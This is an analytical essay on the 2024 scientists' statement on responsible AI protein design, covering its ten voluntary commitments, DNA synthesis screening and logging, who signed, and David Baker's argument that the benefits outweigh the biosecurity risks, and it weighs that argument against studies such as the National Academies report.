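# The 2024 scientists' statement on AI protein design, and David Baker's view that its benefits outweigh its risks

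## What the statement says and how it was written

On 8 March 2024, scientists who use artificial intelligence (AI) to design proteins published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, a statement of shared values with ten voluntary commitments. In its best-known sentence, the signatories judge that the benefits of "current AI technologies" in protein design "far outweigh the potential for harm". Most of the text describes what they will do to keep that judgement true. Signatories are active developers of AI for protein structure or design who accept the ten commitments. Anyone else can join a separate list of supporters, who endorse the statement without taking on the commitments.

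### From a design to a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually of 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that gives the protein its function. Some proteins build muscle, some act as hormones or antibodies, and many are enzymes, which drive chemical reactions in living things. Cells assemble the chains by following instructions in DNA.

Protein design does this in reverse. The designer starts with a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence of amino acids that will produce it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes how David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington, did this with a program called Rosetta. His group drew a shape that no known protein had, and Rosetta computed a sequence of 93 amino acids that should fold into it. They published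 the result, Top7, in 2003.

AI has made protein design faster and more accurate, with specialised tools for different steps. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe several of these tools in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, a comment to the US standards agency. RFdiffusion generates the backbone of a new protein. ProteinMPNN proposes sequences likely to fold into that backbone. AlphaFold2 predicts a sequence's shape, so a designer can use it to check the proposed sequences.

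The design process produces a computer file. Top7 became a protein only when bacteria made it from a gene that Baker's group had put into them. A designer therefore needs DNA, which commercial providers make to order. According to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week.

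Much of the statement's case rests on the manufacture of DNA, which it calls "a key biosecurity checkpoint" because a designed protein can do no harm until somebody physically produces it. The check is DNA synthesis screening. EBRC recommends that the provider compare each ordered sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins, and collect the customer's name, institution, address, phone number and email. If the sequence raises concern, the provider should verify that the customer has a legitimate use for it, and decline the order if it cannot. Providers should also report illegitimate orders and keep records.

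### The Seattle summit and the ten drafters

The statement grew out of a meeting on 25 October 2023 at the Institute for Protein Design in Seattle, the University of Washington centre that Baker directs. UW Medicine's *Institute for Protein Design holds AI safety summit* lists protein designers, research funders, officials from the White House science office, and specialists in cybersecurity, DNA synthesis and emergency response among the participants. The meeting took place a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit and days before President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Afterward, the institute planned to join a wider effort to write voluntary guidelines. An obligation to report research practices that raise concern, later included in the statement, was already being considered.

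Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 Asilomar conference was an "explicit model" for the organisers. That February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met on the Californian coast to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, a new technique for splicing together DNA from different organisms. Scientists had already paused some of the experiments. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference adopted two principles: researchers should treat containment as an essential part of an experiment's design, and the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Participants also sorted experiments into classes and assigned a level of containment to each.

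The statement resembles Asilomar more in its method, with scientists drawing up rules for themselves, than in its result. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) traces the safety guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health back to Asilomar, and every institution that receives the agency's funding must follow them. The protein designers declared no moratorium and defined no classes of risk, and their statement does not affect anyone's funding.

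Ten people prepared the statement. Baker was not one of them, but two worked for his institute, Haydon and its executive director, Lynda Stuart. The other eight were Jeffrey Gray, Alexander Rives, Sarah R. Carter, Samuel Curtis, Claudia Emerson, Andrew Hebbeler, Claire Qureshi and Nicholas Randolph. Gray directs Rosetta Commons, the consortium of laboratories that develops the Rosetta software. In the statement's lists of April 2025, only Gray and Rives are among the signatories, who made its promises. Five of the others are listed as supporters, including Emerson, from an institute for ethics and policy at McMaster University, and Hebbeler, of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. The organisers unveiled the finished text in Boston at Winter RosettaCon, a conference on biomolecular engineering.

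### Two weighings

The drafters set benefits against risks twice, and they put different things on the scales each time.

The famous first comparison of benefits and risks is about the technology, and the word "current" limits it to the tools of early 2024. In the next sentence, the signatories say that, given the advances they expect, "a new proactive risk management approach may be required". A person could therefore sign in good conscience while expecting the tools of a few years later to be dangerous. The comparison is also stated as a belief, held "as scientists engaged in this work". The drafters cite no study and give no figures for either the benefits or the risks, so nothing in the document supports the word "far" in the claim that the benefits far outweigh the risks.

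The second claim comes further down, under the heading of safety and security, where signatories hold that the "benefits of openly sharing scientific methods strongly outweigh potential risks". Unlike the first, it does not include the word "current". The signatories qualify it in the same sentence, after the word "nevertheless", by promising to keep assessing the software, including how it combines with other technologies, and to apply suitable safety measures.

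A reader can accept the first judgement and doubt the second. A tool may do far more good than harm while its developer runs it on a server and can see who uses it, but the balance may change once anyone can download the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take them back. Read strictly, the second judgement does not cover the release of weights. It refers to "scientific methods", while a later sentence in the same paragraph of the statement lists the model, its weights, its training data and its training methods as separate things whose release a developer should assess. The drafters evidently knew the difference, and they left open whether the benefits of sharing weights also "strongly" outweigh the risks.

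### The ten commitments

Each commitment is a single sentence, followed by a list of suggested ways to carry it out. Signatories are to act "in ways that are appropriate for them", so only the sentence itself is binding, to the extent that a voluntary promise can be.

Signatories agree to do research that benefits society and to refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse of their technologies (commitment 1). They also agree to support efforts to prepare for and respond to outbreaks and other emergencies (commitment 2), for instance by joining response teams or working to shorten the time needed to make a vaccine. Outsiders can see this emergency work much more easily than they can see restraint, because a decision not to run an experiment leaves no publication. The first commitment is also hard to apply, because nearly every capability worth assessing could both help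 and harm, and signatories have to judge which effect is greater. For example, Curtis and colleagues point out that a model able to predict how strongly a protein binds to ACE2, the human receptor that the COVID-19 virus uses, could help identify dangerous variants and could equally help develop treatments.

Signatories agree to buy DNA synthesis services only from providers that demonstrate "industry-standard" screening (commitment 3). They also agree to support new ways of screening (commitment 4), for example by building AI tools that detect hazardous sequences or by taking part in secure exercises that look for gaps in existing screening. The purchasing rule is the most concrete of the ten commitments. A university or a journal could check compliance by comparing a laboratory's orders with a public list of providers who attest that they screen, such as the one kept by the Johns Hopkins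 Center for Health Security. The drafters suggest that journals might make screening a condition of publication.

Such a check could confirm that a signatory bought from a provider that claims to screen, but not that the screening works. The statement does not define "industry-standard". The obvious candidate in 2024 was the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which five large providers founded in 2009 and which covers roughly 80% of the industry, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. Providers must demonstrate their screening to join, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that the consortium requires no retesting afterwards. EBRC's 2025 report added that providers had no way to measure how well their own screening performed. The statement's wording also covers "services", so read literally it excludes a laboratory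 that makes DNA on its own benchtop machine.

Two more commitments deal with software. Signatories will continuously evaluate what their own tools can do and "seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks" (commitment 5). They will also support better evaluation methods (commitment 6), because commitment 5 is difficult to keep without them. Developers can test whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but a protein model takes in sequences and coordinates, which don't show what the user intends, and withholding some structures would defeat the purpose of a structure predictor. When Curtis and colleagues looked for existing practice in December 2024, they found interviews with experts, counts of human viruses in the training data and comparisons between versions of a model, but no common method. As far as they could tell, developers had begun all of those evaluations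 only after training the model.

Outsiders can check part of this because some developers publish what they did. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a public catalogue last updated in July 2025, records that the developers of AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold2, acknowledged the possibility of misuse, consulted experts and ran evaluations. Such an entry shows that an assessment took place, but not whether it was a good one.

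The last four commitments concern reporting and review. Signatories will:

- review capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings (commitment 7);
- report concerning research practices (commitment 8), such as an intention to use protein design for harm or a failure to obey the law;
- communicate the benefits and risks of their research (commitment 9), for example by including disclosures when they publish software;
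- revise the principles as needed and share them with newcomers to the field (commitment 10).

Commitment 9 is among the easiest to check, because anyone can read a paper and see whether it discusses risks. People can also see that a meeting took place, like the one in Washington in January 2025 that opened with a presentation of the statement, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025). But secure meetings deliberately keep their most useful content private. Teaching can be checked through course materials, such as the biosecurity module that Gray and Curtis wrote for protein design courses at Johns Hopkins (Rosetta Commons, 2025). Reports about colleagues leave almost no public evidence, and the drafters do not name the "appropriate authorities" who should receive them.

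### Openness as the default

The statement says that signatories' decisions about whether to release a model "should start with the guiding principle of scientific openness" and then take into account efforts to find and reduce meaningful risks before release. It also says that developers should limit access to systems that present "identified meaningful and unresolved risks".

Each of those adjectives narrows the exception. Somebody must have found the risk, it must be more than trivial, and attempts to remove it must have failed. The commitment to evaluate is therefore very important, because the exception never applies unless someone seriously searches for risks.

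The statement also warns that signatories should never overstate risks or use them as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". It has no matching warning against understating risks, although the duty to assess software before sharing it widely discourages that. The warning addresses a suspicion among protein scientists, reported by Curtis and colleagues, that companies had used safety as a cover for commercial secrecy. Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations, to prevent what it called potentially unsafe applications, and some researchers doubted that this was the only reason. Most of the 51 people who answered a survey question on the subject did not find such safety justifications credible. The sample was small, and most of the replies came from a single conference in Denmark, but the result helps to explain why scientists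 worried about misuse would also want protection against false alarms.

The two clauses don't contradict each other, but in practice they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model, and that person must make the case without exaggerating it.

### A worked case

Suppose a signatory's group trains a new model and finds, before release, that it is unusually good at predicting which mutations would help a virus escape immunity. Vaccine designers would want such a tool, but so might someone trying to make an outbreak worse.

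She first has to decide whether the risk is meaningful. The drafters want experts in the relevant field to assess it "in the context of existing risks". If an older public tool already does the job as well, releasing hers adds little danger. They also want the testing done carefully, so that the results do not become a roadmap for misuse.

If the risk is meaningful, she tries to resolve it, for example by removing some of the training data. Before training ESM3-open, the public version of a large protein model, the company EvolutionaryScale removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. It then compared the model with an unfiltered version on several tasks, including predicting viral fitness. If similar filtering removes the worrying ability, she can follow the default and release the model openly.

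If the ability survives, she should limit access, though the drafters do not specify how. She might withhold the weights and let others use the model through a server, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3, while also blocking a small number of viral sequences. Or she might use a shared platform that manages access on behalf of developers. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) proposes such a platform. Carter, one of the ten drafters, led that paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. The developer should also disclose the risk to "appropriate audiences", and could raise it at one of the secure meetings.

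Commitment 5 of the statement requires signatories to seek out and mitigate risks, but it lists limiting a release only as one possible way to do so. The stronger wording, that limits on access "should be followed", appears among the statement's values and principles. Limiting access also costs money. Curtis and colleagues observe that a small academic group may have no means of running access controls, in which case no one outside the group gets the model.

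### What the text leaves out

In that example, the developer makes every decision and nobody checks them. GeekWire reported at the launch that the organisers did not intend to enforce the commitments. The text contains no complaints procedure or penalty. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) makes clear that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signer's university or company.

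The drafters also set no threshold of risk. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had introduced reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ computing operations. The statement instead uses the word "meaningful", which it doesn't define. There is a decent argument for avoiding the order's number, because one of the most effective tools for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, GEMME, would fall far below any such limit. As Curtis and colleagues point out, it trains on an ordinary laptop in minutes. But without a definition of "meaningful", two honest signatories could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. As of the end of 2024, Curtis and colleagues knew of no developer who had decided in advance what test result would require action.

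The statement names no person or body to settle such a disagreement. Assessments should rest on the views of "scientific experts with relevant domain knowledge", but the developer may choose these experts, and they need not come from outside the project.

The statement also omits logging, which means keeping a record of every DNA sequence manufactured so that investigators can trace a later threat to its source. According to Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, the Seattle summit recommended both screening and logging, but the statement, which came six weeks after their editorial, included only screening. The omission matters because screening works only if the provider recognises the danger when the order comes in, while a log is still useful if nobody did. The Institute for Protein Design advocates universal screening and logging on its page *Responsible AI in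 Protein Science*, a little below its description of the statement, so a reader could easily think the signatories had promised logging.

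## Who signed, how it was reported, and what Baker has said

### The names on the two lists

By 24 April 2025, 186 people had signed the statement, and about fifty more had joined a separate list of supporters. Most of the signatories had signed by mid-March 2024. More than 90 researchers had signed when Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported the launch on 8 March, and GeekWire soon raised its figure to more than 100. The Decoder counted 131 within days. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 signatories from 28 countries by 15 March.

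Some of these reports confused signatories with supporters, who are listed separately. The Decoder and Rosetta Commons both named Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as a signatory, but he is on the supporters' list. The mistake was easy to make because LeCun himself posted "Signed" on launch day, as DailyAI reported. Rosetta Commons also counted Raj Panjabi, a former White House biodefence official who is another supporter. If the 154 included more supporters, the true number of signatories that week was a little lower.

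The best-known signatories are Frances Arnold, who shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for her work on enzymes, the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. A few less famous signatories matter more for the question of risk because they work on some of the most capable models in biology. Brian Hie of Stanford and Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, helped to create Evo, a biological AI model trained on whole genomes. Alexander Rives, one of the ten drafters, co-founded EvolutionaryScale, the company that filtered viral sequences out of its public model. But commitment 5, the promise to evaluate and mitigate risks, covers "our protein design software", and a developer could argue that this excludes genome models.

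The supporters include many people who work on preventing misuse, such as Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Jaime Yassif, who works on biosecurity at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Their support does not show that they think the benefits far outweigh the harms, because the drafters made that claim in the name of "scientists engaged in this work", and most of the supporters do not design proteins.

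Supporters from the DNA industry include Emily Leproust, the head of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and James Diggans of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They have expertise that the protein designers lack. They also have a commercial reason to like commitment 3, under which signatories buy DNA from companies that screen.

### What a signature shows

No researchers from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold programs transformed the field, were among the early signatories. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the company followed Google's own AI principles and had consulted outside experts before releasing AlphaFold. The 2025 list includes two DeepMind researchers, Lucy Colwell and Vinicius Zambaldi, but not Demis Hassabis or John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

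People sign as individuals, so Colwell's and Zambaldi's signatures do not commit DeepMind to anything. A missing name may mean only that the person was busy or that the company preferred its own rules. Hassabis did sign a public letter in June 2026 asking Congress for laws on synthetic DNA, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*.

The 186 signatures show that many prominent people in the field were willing to make these promises in public, but they are not a survey of expert opinion. The organisers invited people to agree with a finished text, which gave anyone who thought the risks outweighed the benefits no way to record that view. Nobody has published the number of researchers who saw the invitation and declined. The signatories also build the tools they are judging, and dozens of them work for companies that sell drugs, enzymes or software.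 More than half give an American affiliation, while six work at institutions in China.

A name on the page does not even show that its owner thinks voluntary promises are enough. Mark Dybul, a global health specialist at Georgetown University and one of the first supporters, called the statement "a good start" in an interview for *Nature*. He then said that "we need government action and rules", as Callaway (2024) reported in *Could AI-designed proteins be weaponized?*

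### Four readings that do not quite fit

The *New York Times* wrote, fairly accurately, that Baker "helped shepherd the agreement", in a passage reproduced by OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons*. His institute hosted the summit, but he did not draft the statement, and he signed it on the same terms as everyone else. Readers could easily take it for his personal pledge because the launch reports quoted him more than any other scientist. His signature shows that he accepted the text, but not that he would have chosen its wording, and he had already asked for more on some points, such as logging.

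The statement can also be misread as a judgment about AI in general. UW Medicine wrote in its press release that the signatories "believe the potential benefits of AI outweigh the risks", leaving out "current" and "for protein design". The *Times* quoted the original sentence in full but opened its story with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warning Congress that AI could soon help unskilled people carry out large biological attacks. This makes the protein designers seem to be answering him.

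Amodei was concerned that AI might give novices abilities they lack, most obviously through a chatbot that explains each step. A protein design program doesn't provide that kind of instruction. Its main danger is that it might give someone who already has laboratory skills a molecule they could not otherwise have found. A person could therefore accept the signatories' judgement and still be very worried about chatbots. Ian Haydon, one of the drafters, made a similar distinction when he told GeekWire that "each niche of AI has its own benefits, risks and complexities". The statement touches on the wider problem only where signatories promise to consider how their software works together with other technologies.

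The *Times* reported that the signatories were not trying to hold back the development or distribution of AI. LeCun went further in his launch-day post and recommended controls on synthesis machines, "not the AI research itself". The *Times* description is only partly accurate. The drafters proposed no ban or licensing scheme and made openness the default, but they also wrote that developers should limit access to systems with meaningful, unresolved risks, which would limit distribution. The Decoder reported both that the scientists located the real danger in the equipment and that the statement provided for restricting risky models.

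The *Times* also wrote that the signatories wanted to "regulate the use of equipment" that makes DNA. This interpretation has the least support in the text, which does not propose regulating synthesis machines. The signatories promise to choose their suppliers carefully and to help improve screening. Compulsory screening appears only once, in the optional suggestions under commitment 3, which list "supporting policies that require such screening" as one of several ways to keep the promise.

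The call for regulation that the *Times* attributed to the document was Baker's own view, which he gave in an interview with the newspaper. He said protein design is only the first step, because somebody then has to synthesise DNA to bring the design out of the computer, "and that is the appropriate place to regulate".

*Nature* also inferred a motive, presenting the initiative as partly an attempt to head off "burdensome government regulation". The statement does not express that hope, and its signatories agree to follow whatever commitments on responsible AI their governments enact. Baker, however, had expressed a similar hope six weeks earlier.

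### The editorial with George Church

In late January 2024 Baker and Church published their editorial on biosecurity in *Science*. It remains Baker's fullest public discussion of misuse. Church sits on the advisory board of Baker's institute, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024).

Baker and Church want logging as well as screening because a protein designed from scratch may resemble nothing in nature, so a comparison with known pathogens could miss it. Before making a new piece of DNA, each synthesis machine would have to run an encrypted search for short exact matches. The records would go into repositories, encrypted to protect trade secrets, and officials could open them only in exceptional circumstances and under criteria agreed beforehand. Baker and Church want the same rules to apply in every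 country and to cover benchtop machines, which the statement's purchasing promise leaves out.

Baker and Church argue that a log could catch someone who had evaded screening, because biology is so complex that nobody is likely to create a dangerous agent at the first attempt. An attacker would have to order many variants, and the log would record each one. They also expect the records to deter people.

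The argument is good, within limits. It applies best to somebody who is inventing something new and has to proceed by trial and error. It is weaker against somebody who copies a natural virus, because evolution has already produced a version that works, but ordinary screening can then look for a known sequence. Logging and screening therefore complement each other quite well, though neither helps if the attacker has a machine that keeps no log. A log also identifies the source of a threat only after somebody has noticed it, which may be too late for the first victims, and it will not deter a person who doesn't mind being caught.

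Baker and Church were much less willing to restrict software. They warned that "overly restrictive AI regulations" could hold back protein design, and argued that because its tools are so specialised, their risks should be easier to manage. They also asked funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage "the use of biosecurity as an excuse to not share new methods". The statement has a similar clause but includes the word "unjustified", which implies that there are sometimes good reasons to withhold a method.

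People who want stricter rules for AI models have also used the editorial. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), by scholars at Johns Hopkins and other universities, cites Baker and Church to show that the builders of leading biological models recognise the danger of misuse.

### "At this point"

When the statement came out in March, Baker put its main claim in his own words, telling *Nature* that the potential benefits of AI for protein design "far exceed the dangers at this point". The phrase "at this point" limits his claim to the present, as "current" does in the statement, and leaves him room to change his mind.

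That month his Institute for Protein Design also published *David Baker on AI, open science, and building biotech startups* (2024), an account of a public conversation with him. According to the account, the institute had released its strongest AI design programs, RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN among them, as fully open-source software, so any researcher in the world could use or improve them for free.

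In these remarks, Baker has not addressed the tension between a judgement about benefits and dangers that applied at the time and a software release that is permanent. If the balance shifts, the institute can hold back its next program but cannot recall the ones it has already released. This matters because other people can retrain the existing tools and combine them with newer systems, which could make them more dangerous than they were in 2024. A developer who releases a tool permanently therefore has to judge its future uses as well as its present ones.

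### The Nobel interviews and after

Baker's interviews on 9 October 2024, the day of the Nobel announcement, were almost entirely about benefits. In a recorded telephone call, he talked about drugs that act only at the right time and place in the body, and about proteins that break down pollutants and plastics (Nobel Prize, *I will try to get some sleep*, 2024). He told the news agency AFP that the potential of protein design was "enormous", and his wish list included a universal flu vaccine and better antivenoms (Cebu Daily News, *Nobel chemistry winner sees engineered proteins solving tough problems*, 2024). At a campus news conference, he said the field could "make the world a better place" (Sudermann, *'Kind of a crazy idea'*, 2024). He doesn't discuss misuse in any of these accounts, which isn't very surprising, since the Nobel caller had asked him which effect of protein design would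 be the most beneficial.

Baker did raise the subject of misuse in Stockholm on 6 December, though the interviewer had asked only how AI had changed his field. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with David Baker* (2024), he says that people sometimes ask him whether others could use his methods to do bad things. He answers that this is "certainly possible in principle" and that the community is taking it seriously. But he adds that nature has already produced plenty of bad things, such as the 1918 flu and the Ebola virus, and that he sees "much more potential for AI-based protein design to do good things".

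In the same interview, Baker argues that scientists have a duty to make their results available because public money pays for science, and that ideas people don't share "kind of shrivel up and die". He says that on about three occasions his group has offered its new proteins to the world expert on some problem, only to learn that the expert had already made proteins with the group's own free software. He rightly tells this as a happy story, but it also shows how little the makers of open software know about who is using it.

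That same week, Baker took part in *Nobel Minds*, a televised discussion among the laureates. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the physics prize for his work on neural networks, listed the creation of "bad pathogens" among the urgent risks from AI. When the host later addressed Baker by name, Baker said he could talk about the "real power of AI to do good", then discussed plastics, neurodegenerative disease and cancer. The automatic transcript published by Coconote does not label its speakers, so none of the unattributed remarks about risk can safely be credited to him.

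Baker's later interviews add little on misuse. At a Seattle conference in 2025, he spoke about new kinds of drugs and his fears over cuts to research funding, according to GeekWire's *Nobel winner David Baker on moving from the lunatic fringe*. He was modest about the benefits in GEN's *Protein Design's AI Revolution*, which is based partly on a conversation a year after the prize. He said that scientists can now design proteins on a computer, but that a medicine needs much more than a protein that binds to its target. He also said that better designs will not transform medicine unless biologists understand disease better. He later signed the June 2026 letter on synthetic DNA, which is consistent with what he had said since the editorial.

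Baker also has a financial interest in the field. GeekWire counts 21 biotech companies that he has co-founded. This is a reason to look at his arguments and not rely on his standing. It doesn't make him wrong, and he has given away software that he could have tried to sell.

### Has nature already done worse?

Baker stated his argument from nature in a single sentence, which can be expanded as follows. Someone who wants to kill many people can already try to copy a natural pathogen, and natural pathogens are known to work. Protein design therefore adds little risk unless it lets such a person do something worse or makes the killing easier.

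This is the right comparison, and the statement also asks developers to judge risks "in the context of existing risks". Baker could have strengthened the point by adding that the 1918 flu killed so many people because a virus copies itself and spreads. A designed protein does not reproduce, so an attacker with a new toxin would have to manufacture and deliver every dose. Baker has also said that protein design has limits, telling Ireland (2026) in *‘I think the only limit is our imagination’* that it is "probably not going to do better" where nature has spent a billion years optimising something.

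But in the next sentence of that interview, he says design does have the advantage where "there was no evolutionary pressure" towards the property the designer wants. This is a problem for the argument from nature, because a malicious designer might want just such a property. Evolution favours viruses that spread, not killing for its own sake, and it has never selected for proteins that evade a DNA company's screening software.

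Baker's case for the benefits has the same difficulty. He expects great things from protein design because new proteins could solve modern problems that evolution never had to. But if designers can find good proteins that don't exist in nature, they can presumably find bad ones too, so the proteins found in nature don't limit the possible harm any more than they limit the possible benefit.

Good uses of protein design will surely outnumber bad ones, because far more people want to cure diseases than to cause them. Baker might reply with this argument, and it may be what he meant by "much more potential". But it shows that the benefits outweigh the risks only if the individual harms and benefits are similar in size. One successful attack with a contagious agent might do more harm than a thousand useful enzymes could make up for.

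The argument also leaves out how familiar natural dangers are. Doctors know what Ebola is, and DNA providers know its sequence and can refuse to make it. Baker and Church proposed their log because a designed protein might not resemble anything on the providers' lists. A new danger would also add to the natural ones.

Baker contrasts designed proteins with natural pathogens, but the worst case may combine the two. *AI and biosecurity* identified "novel or enhanced pathogens" that could cause epidemics or pandemics as the greatest concern. Someone making an enhanced pathogen would start with a natural one and use a model to improve on it, so the existence of the 1918 flu is not reassuring, because it could be the starting material. In 2024 the paper acknowledged that this was still some way off, because models could produce only a blurry picture of a new bacterial genome, lacked data, and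 needed laboratory work to check their results. Two years later, *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that scientists had used AI to produce new viruses.

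## What studies show about the benefits and the risks

Neither Baker nor the statement quantifies the benefits or the harms. For "far outweigh" to be true, AI design tools would have to add many times more good than harm. A new vaccine counts in full only if people would otherwise have gone without an equally good one, and an attack counts only to the extent that the tools made it more likely or worse. The worst cases have not happened, so anyone estimating their harm also has to multiply its size by its probability.

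The comparison depends heavily on that probability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the tools save 10,000 lives a year, and the worst plausible misuse would kill ten million people. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved if the tools raised the yearly chance of that catastrophe by one in a thousand. If "far" means that the benefits are ten times as large as the harms, the added chance has to stay below one in ten thousand. Nobody can measure a probability that small directly. The published studies cover narrower questions, such as what has reached patients and whether the safeguards work.

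### One vaccine and many promises

The clearest benefit delivered so far is SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine manufactured in South Korea and built on protein nanoparticles from Baker's Institute for Protein Design. The institute describes it as the world's first computationally designed protein medicine. South Korea and the United Kingdom approved it, and it outperformed AstraZeneca's vaccine in clinical tests, according to Curtis and colleagues. Regulators have therefore accepted a computer-designed protein for use in healthy people.

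SKYCovione is weaker evidence for the statement's claim about "current AI technologies". South Korea gave it full approval in 2022, a year before Baker's group published RFdiffusion, so it shows the value of computational design in general. Other COVID-19 vaccines were also in wide use by then, and the approval does not show how many additional illnesses SKYCovione prevented.

The newer AI tools have shown their benefits mostly in the laboratory. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist and a signatory, told GEN that before these methods perhaps one design in 10,000 worked, "if you're lucky". With them, the success rate rose to a few per cent, so researchers can now test dozens of designs where they once needed thousands. In November 2025, a team including Nathaniel Bennett, formerly of Baker's laboratory, showed that full-length antibodies designed from scratch could bind to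 a chosen spot on a target. Other researchers at the institute have designed proteins that activate the insulin receptor and lower blood sugar for a prolonged period.

GEN reports no clinical trial of any of these proteins, and SKYCovione is the only finished medicine that the institute mentions on its page about responsible AI. Investors expect more medicines. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced $2.1 billion of new funding in May 2026, but patients have not yet gained anything from that money.

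Baker made much the same distinction in his interview with GEN, between the reality of designing proteins on a computer and the hype about designed medicines. By that standard, much of the promise described in the statement, including cures for numerous diseases and help with climate change, is still a hope.

Stuart, Bright and Horvitz, who all appear on the statement's lists, argue in *AI-Enabled Protein Design* (2024) that people underrate the tools as an asset for global health and biosecurity. Curtis and colleagues give the example of EVEscape, a model that forecasts how a virus will mutate. They say it may have been able to predict COVID-19 variants before they spread, though that judgement was made in hindsight.

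An assessment of AI protein design can reasonably count the benefits people hope for, as long as it also counts possible future harms. For example, someone who includes medicines that might exist by 2035 must also include misuse that might occur by then.

### The National Academies study

The most thorough expert assessment is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The US Department of Defense requested it, as Biden's executive order had directed. A committee of twelve reviewed the literature and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. The members saw no classified information and did not intend their report as a threat assessment, so they could judge what the tools can do but had little to say about who might want to misuse them.

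The committee overlapped with the group behind the statement, so the study and the statement are not fully independent opinions. Lynda Stuart, one of the statement's ten drafters, co-chaired the committee with the microbiologist Michael Imperiale. Another member, Alexander Titus, signed the statement, as did Brian Hie, who wrote the committee's background paper on AI models. Baker and Horvitz contributed to the first meeting, as did Dan Hendrycks, a researcher known for his warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. This overlap does not make the findings wrong. The committee needed people who understood the tools, and it also included specialists in infectious disease and biosecurity. Outside reviewers read the draft.

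The committee considered three kinds of harm, from the simplest to the most complex. It judged that AI tools could already design toxins, though the damage would probably stay local. The tools could help only in narrow ways to make an existing pathogen more dangerous, because the data were too limited and the biology too complicated. No tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train a tool to do so. People would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory, and AI did not necessarily make that easier, though the committee warned that automated laboratories might.

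These findings support the signatories' view of the risks, at least for early 2025, because the worst outcomes seemed to be beyond what the design tools could do. The committee did not try to show that the benefits were larger than the risks, let alone far larger. It wrote that there can be "no unassailably objective formula" for predicting the future and deciding where resources should go.

The committee's main advice was to monitor new datasets, which could give early warning of new AI capabilities. AlphaFold depended on a public database of about 200,000 protein structures, and the committee reasoned that other powerful models would also need large, well-organised datasets. It recommended an "if-then" strategy for the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. For example, if researchers found clear links between viruses' genetic sequences and the severity of disease, the agencies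 would then test what AI models could do with that knowledge.

The same report urges federal agencies to pay for large public datasets suited to training AI. Both recommendations are sensible, but they are in tension, since the new datasets could enable the capabilities that the agencies are supposed to watch for. The committee's answer was continual evaluation, with thresholds that would trigger a response, but it left others to set those thresholds.

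One member of the committee, writing in The Connected Ideas Project (2025), described the truth about AI and biosecurity as "neither so dire nor so utopian" as people claim. The committee's finding that no tool could design a virus looked out of date within about six months. The Academies announced the report on 14 March 2025, according to Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*. That September, scientists published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, as *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for detecting AI-enabled threats, recounts. The genomes belonged to a virus that infects bacteria and cannot infect people, and they resembled natural ones closely enough for existing screening to recognise them. The committee's narrower view of pandemic risk may well still hold. What the 2024 statement calls "current" also goes out of date quickly.

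### What the developers said about themselves

When the US standards agency asked for comments on the safety of biological AI models, Curtis and colleagues drew on three sources from their own field: a roundtable in August 2024, a workshop at a Copenhagen conference that November, and their own survey, mostly of people at the same conference. Between 48 and 54 people answered each survey question. The respondents were self-selected and came from a consortium with members in more than 100 laboratories.

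About half had come across at least one paper whose safety or security implications concerned them. They also disagreed widely about whether safety or security ever justifies limiting access to a tool. The statement's 186 signatures suggest more agreement than this group showed.

Most respondents felt confident that they could evaluate the risks of their own work. When asked how they had done so, some described checks on individual proteins, but nobody gave an example of testing an AI model. This may partly reflect who responded, since the survey did not single out developers and many respondents may only have used the tools. Even so, respondents' confidence is poor evidence that they can judge these risks well, particularly when their careers depend on the answer.

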